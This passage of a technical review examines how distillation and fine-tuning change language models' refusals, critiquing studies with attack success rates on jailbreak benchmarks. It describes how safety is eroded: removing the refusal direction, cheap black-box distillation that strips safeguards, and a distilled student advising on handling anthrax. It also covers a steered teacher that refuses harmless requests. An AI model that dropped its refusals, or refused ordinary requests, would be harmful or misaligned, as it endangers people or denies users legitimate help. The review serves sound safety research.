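Later developers have also skipped that stage. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes how Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B partly on text from a much larger Qwen3 model and partly by on-policy distillation, without giving it any reinforcement learning. Unlike the teacher of DeepSeek's students, the large Qwen3 model had completed all its training, including general reinforcement learning, before it served as a teacher. Comparing Qwen3-8B with its teacher would therefore test inheritance more cleanly than comparing any of DeepSeek's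 students with R1, because the model available to testers is the one the student learned from.

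## Students trained on a safer model's refusals

The students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 were trained on few refusals, so they had little chance to inherit any. But a student can end up less safe than its starting model even when its training data consists of a safer model's answers to harmful requests, which should make inheritance easiest.

### Fine-tuning on o1-mini's answers

Chat models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in another language. Zhang and colleagues (not the China Unicom team) tried to fix this by distilling the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. They sent it 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection and fine-tuned three small chat models on its answers. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, here about 0.5% of the total.

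The test was MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The training data did not include six of those languages, among them Korean and Swahili. o1-mini gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, fewer than any of the three students did before training, so each student had a safer teacher. The table shows attack success rates.

| Student | Starting model | Distilled, main run | Distilled, average of all runs | Trained on plain refusals only |
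|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

In the main run, all three students became less safe, and the researchers concluded that response-based distillation systematically degrades safety. Their repeated runs support this for two of the three students. Gemma's rate stayed between 18.8% and 21.6% over five runs, and Qwen's between 8.2% and 8.9%, both well above the starting models' rates.

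The Llama result doesn't hold up. The main run was the worst of four, and in the other three the student gave slightly fewer harmful answers than its starting model. (The paper prints an average of 12.73%, but the four runs it lists average 12.37%.) In those three runs, safe answers still fell from 77.3% to about 71%, because more of the student's answers were incoherent or off topic. Llama had become a somewhat worse model without becoming more or less willing to help with harmful requests.

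Size and training method don't explain the failures. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three larger models, and the share of harmful answers rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. When they trained all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead of using LoRA, 19.8% of its answers were harmful. Lower learning rates, which make each update to the weights smaller, didn't produce a net improvement.

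In one example, the teacher's refusal did not transfer at all. A test prompt in Korean asked whether to wear gloves when putting anthrax in an envelope. o1-mini refused to answer. The Llama student, which had trained on thousands of o1-mini's refusals but none in Korean, recommended wearing gloves.

### Which of the proposed causes the researchers tested

The researchers propose three causes that may compound one another: borderline answers in the training data, amplification of the teacher's own faults, and forgetting. They tested only the effect of borderline answers, and that test has gaps.

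o1-mini often didn't simply refuse. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it mentioned the autobahns and lower unemployment, then explained that these couldn't be separated from a genocidal ideology. The Gemma student, given the same question, condemned Hitler but went on to list themes that had "resonated" with Germans, antisemitism among them. It had picked up the teacher's habit of engaging with a sensitive subject but not the care with which the teacher did so. Earlier work by He, Xia and Henderson had already linked training on such material to a loss of safety, even when every answer in it is harmless.

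Zhang and colleagues used another model, Gemma-3-12B, to sort all of o1-mini's answers. It labeled 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which are technically safe but either discuss a harmful subject in depth or use a format, such as lists, that earlier research had linked to lost safety. The other 9.7% fit neither category.

The researchers then trained new students on the simple refusals alone. This roughly halved the rate of harmful answers for all three students compared with training on everything (last column of the table). Llama and Qwen became safer than their starting models, and Qwen's rate of 4.0% was close to the teacher's. Gemma was still more than twice as likely to give a harmful answer as before distillation.

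These large effects make the quality of the teacher's answers the best-supported explanation, but the experiment changed several things at once. Restricting the data to simple refusals also removed the 2,734 answers in the "neither" group, which by definition includes any in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request. A few hundred such answers might do more damage than thousands of careful essays on history. The smaller dataset also meant 43% less training, and no control student was trained on a random 57% of the answers.

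It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from good judgment. A model trained only on short refusals may start refusing everything, and it would then score very well on MultiJail, which contains only harmful prompts. The researchers didn't test the students on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The second proposed cause is that distillation magnified o1-mini's own 3.1% failure rate. This is plausible in general, since *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so as training relies more heavily on the teacher. But Zhang and colleagues support the idea only with studies of gender bias and deliberately poisoned data. They could have checked whether their students failed on the same prompts as o1-mini, or trained a student without the answers in which o1-mini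 complied. The "neither" group probably contained many of those answers, so some of the benefit credited to removing borderline answers could have come from removing o1-mini's failures.

The researchers call forgetting the most significant cause of the safety loss. They argue that training on a narrow task overwrites what a model knew before, including its original safety training. As evidence, they report that scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama, from 60.6% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen. The students clearly forgot something. But after training on simple refusals alone, Llama scored 61.5% in math, slightly worse than with the full data, while its rate of harmful answers fell by more than half. If forgetting had caused most of the safety loss, one would expect math scores and safety to recover together.

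Other researchers have found the same loss in math performance. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a method that fine-tunes reasoning models on short, formulaic refusals can restore their refusals but substantially weaken their reasoning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of this loss to imitating whole responses. A few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses, but ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reproduce every token, including those that have nothing to do with safety.

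### Learning to reason about a safety policy

A short refusal doesn't include the reason the request was harmful. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which is meant to teach the student those reasons. The training data contains reasoning traces in which a model works out what a written safety policy requires, so the student should learn to apply the policy to requests it has never seen.

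The method has four steps:

1. The developers collect harmful and harmless prompts, label each with a category such as "privacy" or "illicit behavior", and write a policy for each category. One policy, for instance, forbids instructions for hacking into a system but allows a historical account of how famous hackers worked.
2. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy. It reasons about what the policy requires, citing it, and then answers.
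3. A separate model scores the results, and the developers discard the bad ones. They also delete the policy from the prompts that remain.
4. The student trains on the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer. Since it never sees the policy, it has to learn the policy's content from the traces. Reinforcement learning often follows.

In OpenAI's version, the model that writes the traces can be the same one that later learns from them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied teachers that are different from their students and stronger. The seven teachers were Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The six students were small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. For each of the 42 pairings, the researchers trained the student on the teacher's answers to prompts from a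 41,000-prompt safety collection, after filtering the answers with Meta's Llama Guard.

DeepSeek's distilled models are odd choices for safety teachers because they had no documented safety training. They could still write useful examples when they were given the policy and their outputs were filtered. The table gives attack success rates for five of the teachers on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics. It leaves out Gemma because the paper gives no starting figure for it.

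| Student | Starting model | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | R1-distilled Llama 8B | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | R1-distilled Llama 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1% | 14.4% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1% | 26.4% | 26.5% | 24.0% | 18.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 35.5% | 28.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 54.2% |
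| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 25.6% | 47.3% | 20.4% |

Most students became safer, some much safer. Across all seven teachers, the attack success rate fell in 22 of the 35 combinations that have a starting figure. It fell in 27 of 35 on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, and in 29 of 35 on the 313 forbidden questions of StrongREJECT. The better students also resisted an attacker that kept rewriting its prompts. Such attacks succeeded 68% of the time on the original Qwen2.5-7B and 18% on a distilled version.

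These results contradict any general claim that training on another model's answers ruins a student's safety. But Llama Guard both filtered the training data and scored the final answers, so any kind of harmful answer it misclassifies as safe would have stayed in the training data and been missed by the test.

### Why a safer teacher did not always help

Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer. Llama-3.2-1B improved to 11.0% when it learned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but got much worse, at 47.3%, when it learned from the 70-billion-parameter one. Among the Qwen teachers, each step up in size made the Qwen2.5-7B student less safe on WildJailbreak. Shi and colleagues had earlier found that the gap between teacher and student grows with the difference in their sizes, but Pathmanathan and Huang found no such pattern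 when they tested more models and used more data.

A shared origin didn't determine the result either. DeepSeek built its 14-billion-parameter teacher from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, so the teacher was closely related to the Qwen2.5-14B student. The student reached 15.4% with this teacher and 9.8% with the unrelated Llama 8B teacher.

Pathmanathan and Huang don't establish why. Part of the reason may be that Llama Guard filters out many of the harmful answers a less safe teacher writes, so the students' training data could be about equally safe whichever teacher produced it. The teachers would still differ in how they reason, and a small model may find some styles much easier to learn than others. QwQ-32B's students fit this explanation. The 1.5-billion-parameter student became less safe with QwQ as its teacher, but it also seems to have learned badly in general, solving only 5.7% of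 GSM8K problems, compared with 20% to 46% with the other teachers.

Students of the smallest teacher, which has 1.5 billion parameters, probably look safe because they have lost ability. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its general ability with this teacher. Qwen2.5-7B was safest on WildJailbreak with it, but solved only 24.0% of the math problems, compared with 76.7% when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was the teacher. A developer who chose a teacher only by its student's safety score would pick the one that reduced the student's ability most.

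### Evidence that unsafe answers come from the starting model

Pathmanathan and Huang found that their students were inconsistent. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, more than half of the answers were safe for a large share of the prompts a student had failed at first. In one example, a Qwen2.5-1.5B student was asked, in a fictional framing, to describe how a scientist might make a virus deadlier. One of its answers declined. The student had learned to consult a policy, but in another answer it consulted the wrong one, on harassment and hate speech, found no violation, and decided to comply.

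The researchers suspected that the unsafe answers were left over from the starting model. To check, they measured how differently the student and its starting model predicted each token of the same text:

$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid t_{<n})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid t_{<n})\big)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_L$ are the tokens of the prompt and the answer together, $p_S$ gives the student's probabilities, and $p_0$ gives the starting model's. A low value means the student predicts much as it did before distillation. Unsafe answers had lower values on average than safe ones. The difference between safe and unsafe answers was clearer in the models' activations. At the last token of an unsafe answer, the student's activations pointed in nearly the same direction as its starting model's.

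They then used this to choose among eight sampled answers, picking the one whose activations least resembled the starting model's. This cut the attack success rate, in relative terms, by an average of 28.2% on DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. Picking an answer at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after reinforcement learning. Choosing answers this way also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on a general knowledge test, since the chosen answer isn't always the best one.

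This is good evidence that unsafe answers resemble the starting model's behavior, but weaker evidence about where they come from. If the starting model would have complied with a request, any refusal will differ from its behavior, whatever caused the unsafe answers, so selecting for difference would simply select refusals. The researchers did compare ordinary chat models with their raw versions, where selecting for difference barely helped, and they infer that the leftover behavior is a by-product of teaching a model to reason.

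The paper's own results also complicate the idea that students simply keep their starting models' faults. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher, the students' safety ranking almost reversed. The two students that started safest, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, finished with the highest attack success rates, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, which started at 48.1%, finished with the lowest. Some of the unsafe answers must therefore come from what distillation did to the students' existing refusals.

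### A teacher that refuses almost everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made a safe teacher out of the student itself. The team took the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified and added it to a chat model's activations at every token. They then used the altered model as the teacher for an unaltered copy.

This teacher is useless as a chatbot because it refused between 96% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions. When asked who Larry Page is, one version said it couldn't give guidance on illegal activities, and another declined to explain how to clean a showerhead. But the teacher also answered almost no harmful requests. Its average attack success rate over seven sets of harmful prompts was 0.07% for one of the four models and zero for the other three.

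The difficulty is to pass on the teacher's refusals without making the student useless. Li and colleagues first identified 50 "safety tokens". They had the teacher refuse 160 harmless instructions and, at each of the first few positions in a refusal, compared the probability the teacher gave every token with the probability the unaltered model gave it. The tokens with the largest increases each received a vote, and the 50 with the most votes were selected. They include openings such as "Sorry" and words that appear slightly later in the response, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

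The student then trained by on-policy distillation on just 100 harmful prompts. It wrote eight answers to each, and the loss compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every token of its own text, but only for the set $C$ of 50 safety tokens:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S^\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\sum_{c \in C} p_S^\theta(c \mid y_{<n}, x)\log\frac{p_S^\theta(c \mid y_{<n}, x)}{p_T(c \mid y_{<n}, x)}\Big]$$

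This is the reverse KL divergence with most of the vocabulary left out. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses the full version for a similar purpose. It uses the reverse form because safety training only requires the student to avoid unsafe answers, not to reproduce every answer the teacher might give.

Leaving out most of the vocabulary also means that the loss pulls the student toward the teacher's refusals but stops well short of copying them. A term of the form $p \log (p/q)$ is smallest when $p = q/e$, or about 37% of $q$, rather than when $p = q$, and the omitted tokens are free to take up the remaining probability, which is consistent with the results.

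| Model | Attack success rate | General ability | Refusals of harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

Each pair gives the starting model and then the student. The attack success rate is averaged over the seven sets, and general ability over five tests of knowledge, instruction following, math and code. Both Qwen students gave about a third as many harmful answers as before and lost almost no general ability. The Llama students improved much less, and the change for Llama-3-8B is too small to be meaningful. The Llama training used a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain the smaller improvement.

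None of the students came close to refusing everything, as the teacher did. This is probably mainly because every training prompt was harmful, and the students could evidently still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so they learned to refuse mainly the harmful ones. Still, refusals of harmless instructions nearly doubled for both Qwen students, the two that gained the most safety. The 805 harmless instructions were also everyday requests. Over-refusal usually shows up on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and the researchers didn't report a test of those.

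The small loss in ability also depends on how the model chooses its tokens. The table's figures for attacks and for most of the ability tests were measured with the model always picking its most probable token. With ordinary random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's score on harder math problems fell from 35.4% to 23.8%, and its general ability fell by about 4.5 points.

Small changes could make the method fail. It worked when Li and colleagues used the steered teacher's refusals to find the safety tokens. When they used text from the unaltered Llama-3-8B instead, the 50 tokens were mostly line breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines, and its attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%. The teacher was as strict as before, so even a teacher that refuses every harmful request can produce a dangerous student.

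### What separates the successes from the failures

The experiments with o1-mini and SafeSteer differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them directly can't identify the cause. SafeSteer used an altered copy of the student as its teacher and 100 prompts instead of 28,190. It trained the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, used responses written by the student instead of the teacher, and limited the loss to 50 tokens. Experiments that varied fewer of these factors suggest that some matter more than others.

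How much the student already refused seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues distilled o1-mini into six models. In the three with the lowest initial attack success rates, between 3% and 5%, the rate rose by 7 to 17 points, while in the other three it rose by less than 3. Pathmanathan and Huang mostly started with much more permissive models, and most of those became safer. Both patterns make sense if fine-tuning on a given set of answers pulls different students toward a similar level of safety, which would make permissive students safer and careful ones less safe. Six models are too few to prove this, and two of the three whose safety declined most were Gemmas, so something particular to that family could be responsible.

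SafeSteer's Qwen students are the exception, since they started below 5% and still became safer. This may be because their teacher almost always refused harmful prompts, whereas barely more than half of o1-mini's answers were plain refusals. The success of simple refusals in Zhang's experiment supports this explanation.

Using a student's own model as its teacher, rather than a different one, also appears to protect the student's other abilities. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had two small reasoning models write safety data and trained each on the other's. This cut the average rate of harmful answers from one of DeepSeek's distilled models by 14.3 percentage points, but it consistently damaged reasoning, where Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) similarly repairs a model that fine-tuning has made unsafe by using the model's earlier, safe version as its teacher.

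SafeSteer provides limited evidence about inheritance because its teacher had no ability to refuse that the student lacked. The method strengthens a model's existing refusals, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a starting model that can refuse. Someone who distills a competitor's chatbot into a raw model starts with no refusals to strengthen.

The use of probabilities probably helped, though the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study, then under review, in which logit-based distillation damaged safety about 50% more than training on text. But in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), logit-based distillation made a model much safer. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful material until it gave misaligned answers about 75% of the time on average. They then trained it on 800 examples of the same material, but with a safe teacher's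 probabilities as the target, and the rate fell to about 3%. The teacher's probabilities evidently influenced the student more than the text did. Since neither model wrote the text during this training, the experiment also shows that a student can become safer without on-policy distillation.

Training a teacher longer on safety examples doesn't always make its student safer. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that students scored 77.8% on one safety benchmark when their teacher had made two passes through the examples, but only 55.7% when it had made five. With a good teacher, though, a student can become safer than the teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), a student that trained only on the tokens most relevant to safety matched its teacher's safety by step 200 and then surpassed it.

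Safety training can also make a model less safe when no teacher is involved. Li and colleagues compared their method with others, including one that trains a model on examples of preferred and rejected answers, half chosen for helpfulness and half for safety. That method raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 3.75% to 15.76%, a larger increase than all but one of Zhang's students showed after training on o1-mini's answers. The o1-mini experiment had no control student, so the damage can't be attributed to distillation itself. Budathoki and colleagues had such a control for harmless data and found that plain fine-tuning did about as much harm as distillation, but none of these experiments included a matching student trained on refusals written by people.

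## Students trained only on harmless tasks

Most developers who distill a model want it to do ordinary work better, so nothing in their training data reinforces the refusals that a chat model already has. Budathoki and colleagues studied this with three small chat models, which all became more permissive after distillation on the Dolly collection. They attribute the change to the format of the training prompts, especially the format the student sees. Their results show that format has a large effect, but they don't show that the student's format matters more than the teacher's.

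### How the experiment worked

Dolly holds about 15,000 everyday instructions with reference answers. One asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The researchers trained on 11,435 of them, in eight passes, using LoRA. Each student had a larger teacher from its own family: an 8-billion-parameter Llama for the 3-billion one, a 9-billion Gemma for the 2-billion one, and a 7-billion Qwen for the 3-billion one. The loss has two parts:

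$$L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log p_S^\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_T(y\mid x)-\log p_S^\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the Dolly data. The term weighted by $1-\alpha$ shrinks as the student gives the reference answer a higher probability. The term weighted by $\alpha$ is the KL divergence between teacher and student. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives fine-tuning without a teacher. For distillation, the researchers set it to 0.5.

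They prepared the instructions in two formats. The chat format wraps each message in the model's own turn markers. The non-chat format replaces these markers with an introductory sentence and two plain headings. An earlier paper on ordinary fine-tuning, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), found that such templates strongly affect how much safety survives. It recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one only when the model is in use.

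Budathoki and colleagues ran four safety tests. They used the chat format for every student because deployed chatbots use it. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, and JailbreakBench has 200. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts across 44 categories of harm. HarmBench has 320 harmful behaviors, and another model wrote five prompts for each. The table gives attack success rates. Its last column is a usefulness score from 0 to 100, which measures how closely a model's wording matches the reference answers on four sets of ordinary instructions.

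| Model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Llama, non-chat distillation | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Llama, chat distillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma, starting model | 0.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Gemma, non-chat distillation | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
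| Gemma, chat distillation | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen, starting model | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| Qwen, non-chat distillation | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Qwen, chat distillation | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

All twelve rates rose after distillation in the chat format, but by very different amounts. Gemma complied with half of SORRY-Bench's prompts but refused nearly everything in AdvBench, so someone who ran only AdvBench would have missed most of the loss of refusals.

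In the non-chat format, only Llama's HarmBench rate rose by more than about three points, to 29.8%, and that result is probably a fluke. When Budathoki and colleagues repeated the non-chat training with two other versions of the distillation loss, Llama scored 12.6% and 12.5%, almost the same as before training. Plain non-chat fine-tuning gave 12.2%. They still cite the 29.8% as a sign that distillation weakens refusals even without chat markers, and use it to argue that non-chat students aren't safer merely because they follow instructions less well.

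### Whose format does the damage

The researchers also trained students whose teachers read the same instructions in the other format. The table gives attack success rates for all four combinations.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-chat | Non-chat | 29.8% | 27.4% | 14.3% | 19.2% |
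| Non-chat | Chat | 11.4% | 26.4% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Non-chat | 13.4% | 28.3% | 12.8% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 30.9% | 19.6% | 51.4% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause. They base this on rates rising by 1.2 to 2.3 points over the starting model when only the student had the chat format, but by less than a point when only the teacher did. These increases are tiny compared with Gemma's 35-point rise when both student and teacher had the format.

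If the student's format were the main cause, switching the student to the chat format should weaken safety whichever format the teacher uses. For Llama on HarmBench, the switch raised the rate from 11.4% to 39.8% with a chat-format teacher but lowered it from 29.8% to 13.4% with a non-chat teacher. Switching the teacher's format has nearly the same two effects, and the rate is high when the two formats match. If the 29.8% really is a fluke, Llama follows the same pattern as Gemma, and serious damage requires the chat format on both sides. The researchers come close to saying this when they call matched chat-format distillation the primary source of the loss, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the student's format.

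Comparison with plain fine-tuning makes the teacher's influence easier to see. Fine-tuning Gemma in the chat format without a teacher took it to 53.2% on SORRY-Bench. Adding a teacher that read the chat format barely changed the rate (51.4%). With a teacher that read the non-chat format, the rate was only 18.3%, even though half of the loss still came from the same chat-format fine-tuning. The non-chat teacher's probabilities may have protected the student's refusals, or the mismatched training may have failed and the student stayed safe because it learned little. Usefulness scores for the mismatched students would help settle this, but the researchers report only their safety.

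It is also unclear how safe the teachers were. The main text describes them as ordinary chat models, while an appendix describes them as fine-tuned. The appendix is probably right, because the Llama teacher's usefulness score there is 30.4, close to the 30.3 of a copy fine-tuned on Dolly in the chat format and far from the original chat model's 20.2. This could matter a great deal for Gemma, because the same fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter model's SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. The Gemma student may have copied a teacher that had already lost many of its refusals, although plain fine-tuning without a teacher did as much damage. Simple copying can't explain the Llama student's permissiveness, because its HarmBench rate was 39.8%, against 8.7% for the original chat model and 15.7% for the fine-tuned copy.

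### What the non-chat format saves and what it costs

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training a model in the non-chat format and deploying it in the chat format. They suspect that refusals are tied to the chat markers, so harmless training with those markers overwrites the link, while training without them mostly preserves it.

However, some of the damage from non-chat training remains, and it appears when the test prompts also omit the markers. Tested that way on SORRY-Bench, the non-chat Llama student had an attack success rate of 50.6%, against 35.2% for its starting model. Gemma's rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. On HarmBench, Gemma's rate nearly doubled, Qwen's rose by 4.5 points and Llama's fell slightly. The advice protects hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a company that hosts a chatbot can ensure every request has the markers, while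 anyone who downloads a model can leave them out.

The chat-format students were damaged in both formats. Gemma's did worst, complying with 71.5% of SORRY-Bench prompts that had no markers.

The non-chat format also loses much of the usefulness gained from distillation. Chat distillation raised Gemma's usefulness score by 7.8 points, while non-chat distillation raised it by 1.3. The gains were 6.5 and 1.5 points for Qwen, and 9.2 and 4.9 for Llama. Mixing the formats helps a little. With half of the examples in each format, Gemma got about 90% of the extra usefulness that the chat format brings and about 60% of the extra harm on SORRY-Bench.

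These usefulness scores are higher when a student's wording is closer to the reference answer. A student trained on Dolly will pick up Dolly's style, so some of the gain may come only from style. On one of the four sets, the 80 Vicuna questions, all three chat-format students scored slightly lower than their starting models.

### Movement of the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues found that each model's refusal direction shifted a lot after chat distillation and very little after non-chat distillation. They also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along that direction. In Gemma, the gap fell from 369 to 176 after chat distillation, but only to 356 after non-chat distillation. In Qwen, it fell from 118 to 83 after chat distillation and to 111 after non-chat distillation. In Llama, it hardly changed in either case.

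The comparison is weakened by how the researchers computed the direction. They took the harmless prompts from Dolly, the collection the students had trained on, and ran every model in the chat format for this test. The chat students had therefore trained on this kind of input in the same format, so their activations on harmless prompts would probably have changed even if their refusals had not. Harmless prompts from another collection would have given a cleaner measurement.

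A small experiment on 40 harmful prompts tested whether the direction controls refusals. Removing it from the chat-distilled students raised the attack success rate from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's rate fell, but only because nine of its answers became repetitive or off topic. Adding the starting model's direction to the non-chat students lowered all three rates, to zero in two cases. So the direction still affects refusals after distillation. The experiment doesn't show that the direction's movement caused the loss of safety, because the researchers restored the original direction in the non-chat students, where it had not moved. They would have needed to restore it in the chat students to test this.

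There is better evidence of cause from ordinary fine-tuning. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained three chat models for ten passes on about 17,000 harmless reasoning problems and dialogues. The refusal direction drifted in all of them, most sharply in the first pass. The average attack success rate, counted by searching for refusal phrases, rose from 6.1% to 61.2% for Llama 2, from 5.7% to 71.3% for Llama 3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% for Qwen2. The researchers then added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $L_{\text{ft}}$:

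$$L = L_{\text{ft}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\big|\,\mathbf{r}_l^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}_{l,j} - \mathbf{r}_l^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}^{0}_{l,j}\big|\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_l$ is the original refusal direction at layer $l$, $\mathbf{x}_{l,j}$ is the current activation at token $j$ of a training answer, and $\mathbf{x}^{0}_{l,j}$ is the same activation before training. The penalty grows as the activations shift along the refusal direction, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A strong penalty early in training cut the final rates to 20.5%, 37.9% and 33.5%, removing between half and three quarters of the increase, with no loss of accuracy on the reasoning task. Movement along this direction therefore seems to cause much of the damage, even without a teacher.

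### Does the teacher make it worse?

Plain fine-tuning on the same data is the natural control for distillation, but Budathoki and colleagues almost certainly report some of its results as fractions instead of percentages. In the chat format, their table gives fine-tuned Llama 0.04 on AdvBench and 0.07 on JailbreakBench, next to 4.99 and 8.75 for distilled Llama. As percentages, the fine-tuned figures would mean that training on harmless instructions had almost eliminated unsafe answers. As fractions, they equal 4% and 7%. Gemma's fine-tuning figures are almost certainly fractions too, since its entry of 0.015 after non-chat fine-tuning matches its starting rate of 1.5%.

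With that correction, plain fine-tuning in the chat format gave 4.0% and 7.0% for Llama, and 2.8% and 5.5% for Gemma. Distillation was worse in all four cases, by less than two points. Averaged over the four tests and three students, the attack success rate was 19.0% after plain fine-tuning and 21.2% after distillation, and most of that gap comes from Llama's HarmBench score.

The choice of distillation loss made a larger difference. With the reverse KL divergence, the chat-format Llama scored 26.6% on HarmBench instead of 39.8%, and Gemma scored 41.3% on SORRY-Bench instead of 51.4%. Both models were also slightly more useful. Gemma did 12 points better on SORRY-Bench when distilled this way than after plain fine-tuning, so training on a teacher's probabilities isn't always worse than training on text alone.

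Zhang and colleagues say that distilling from logits does about 50% more damage than distilling from text. They took this figure from *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous paper submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They report that the paper's experiments focused on logit-based distillation and that response-based distillation could also make a model less safe. They don't say whether the 50% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points, or which models and tests it comes from.

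The submission's explanation is that, on safety tests, the next-token predictions of students trained on logits became less certain and the meaning of their answers drifted in unexpected ways. The uncertainty could matter because a student that assigns less probability to a refusal's first words will more often begin by complying.

Budathoki and colleagues' data can't confirm or refute the 50% figure, because their fine-tuned students learned from Dolly's reference answers and not from text that the teachers wrote. A fair test would train two students on the same prompts with the same teacher, one on the teacher's text and the other on its probabilities. A third student could learn from a fake teacher that gives every option the same probability. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* used this control with image, audio and very small language models. Students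 with the fake teacher often improved more than those with a real one. If a fake teacher weakened refusals as much as a real one, the cause would be the form of the training signal and not anything the student learned from its teacher.

Response-based distillation on harmless text can also produce a very permissive student. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) put medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of its answers for about $12. Of 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for Meditron and 23 for Llama before this training. On 5,000 machine-written prompts, the student gave unsafe answers 65.3% of the time, compared with 48.9% for Meditron and 47.7% for the original Llama.

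It is less clear that the student lost any refusals. Jahan and Sun describe the starting model as the base version of Llama-3, and it already gave a substantive answer to 78% of the 50 prompts. The teacher's figures are puzzling, since it supposedly gave substantive answers to only 14% of those prompts but unsafe answers to 66%. On the larger set, most of the student's increase over its starting model came from a category that the judge, Llama Guard, labels "specialized advice", which includes dosages and step-by-step medical procedures. A model trained on 25,000 medical answers will probably give more of that advice even if it is no more likely to comply with harmful requests.

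## Traits that pass through unrelated data

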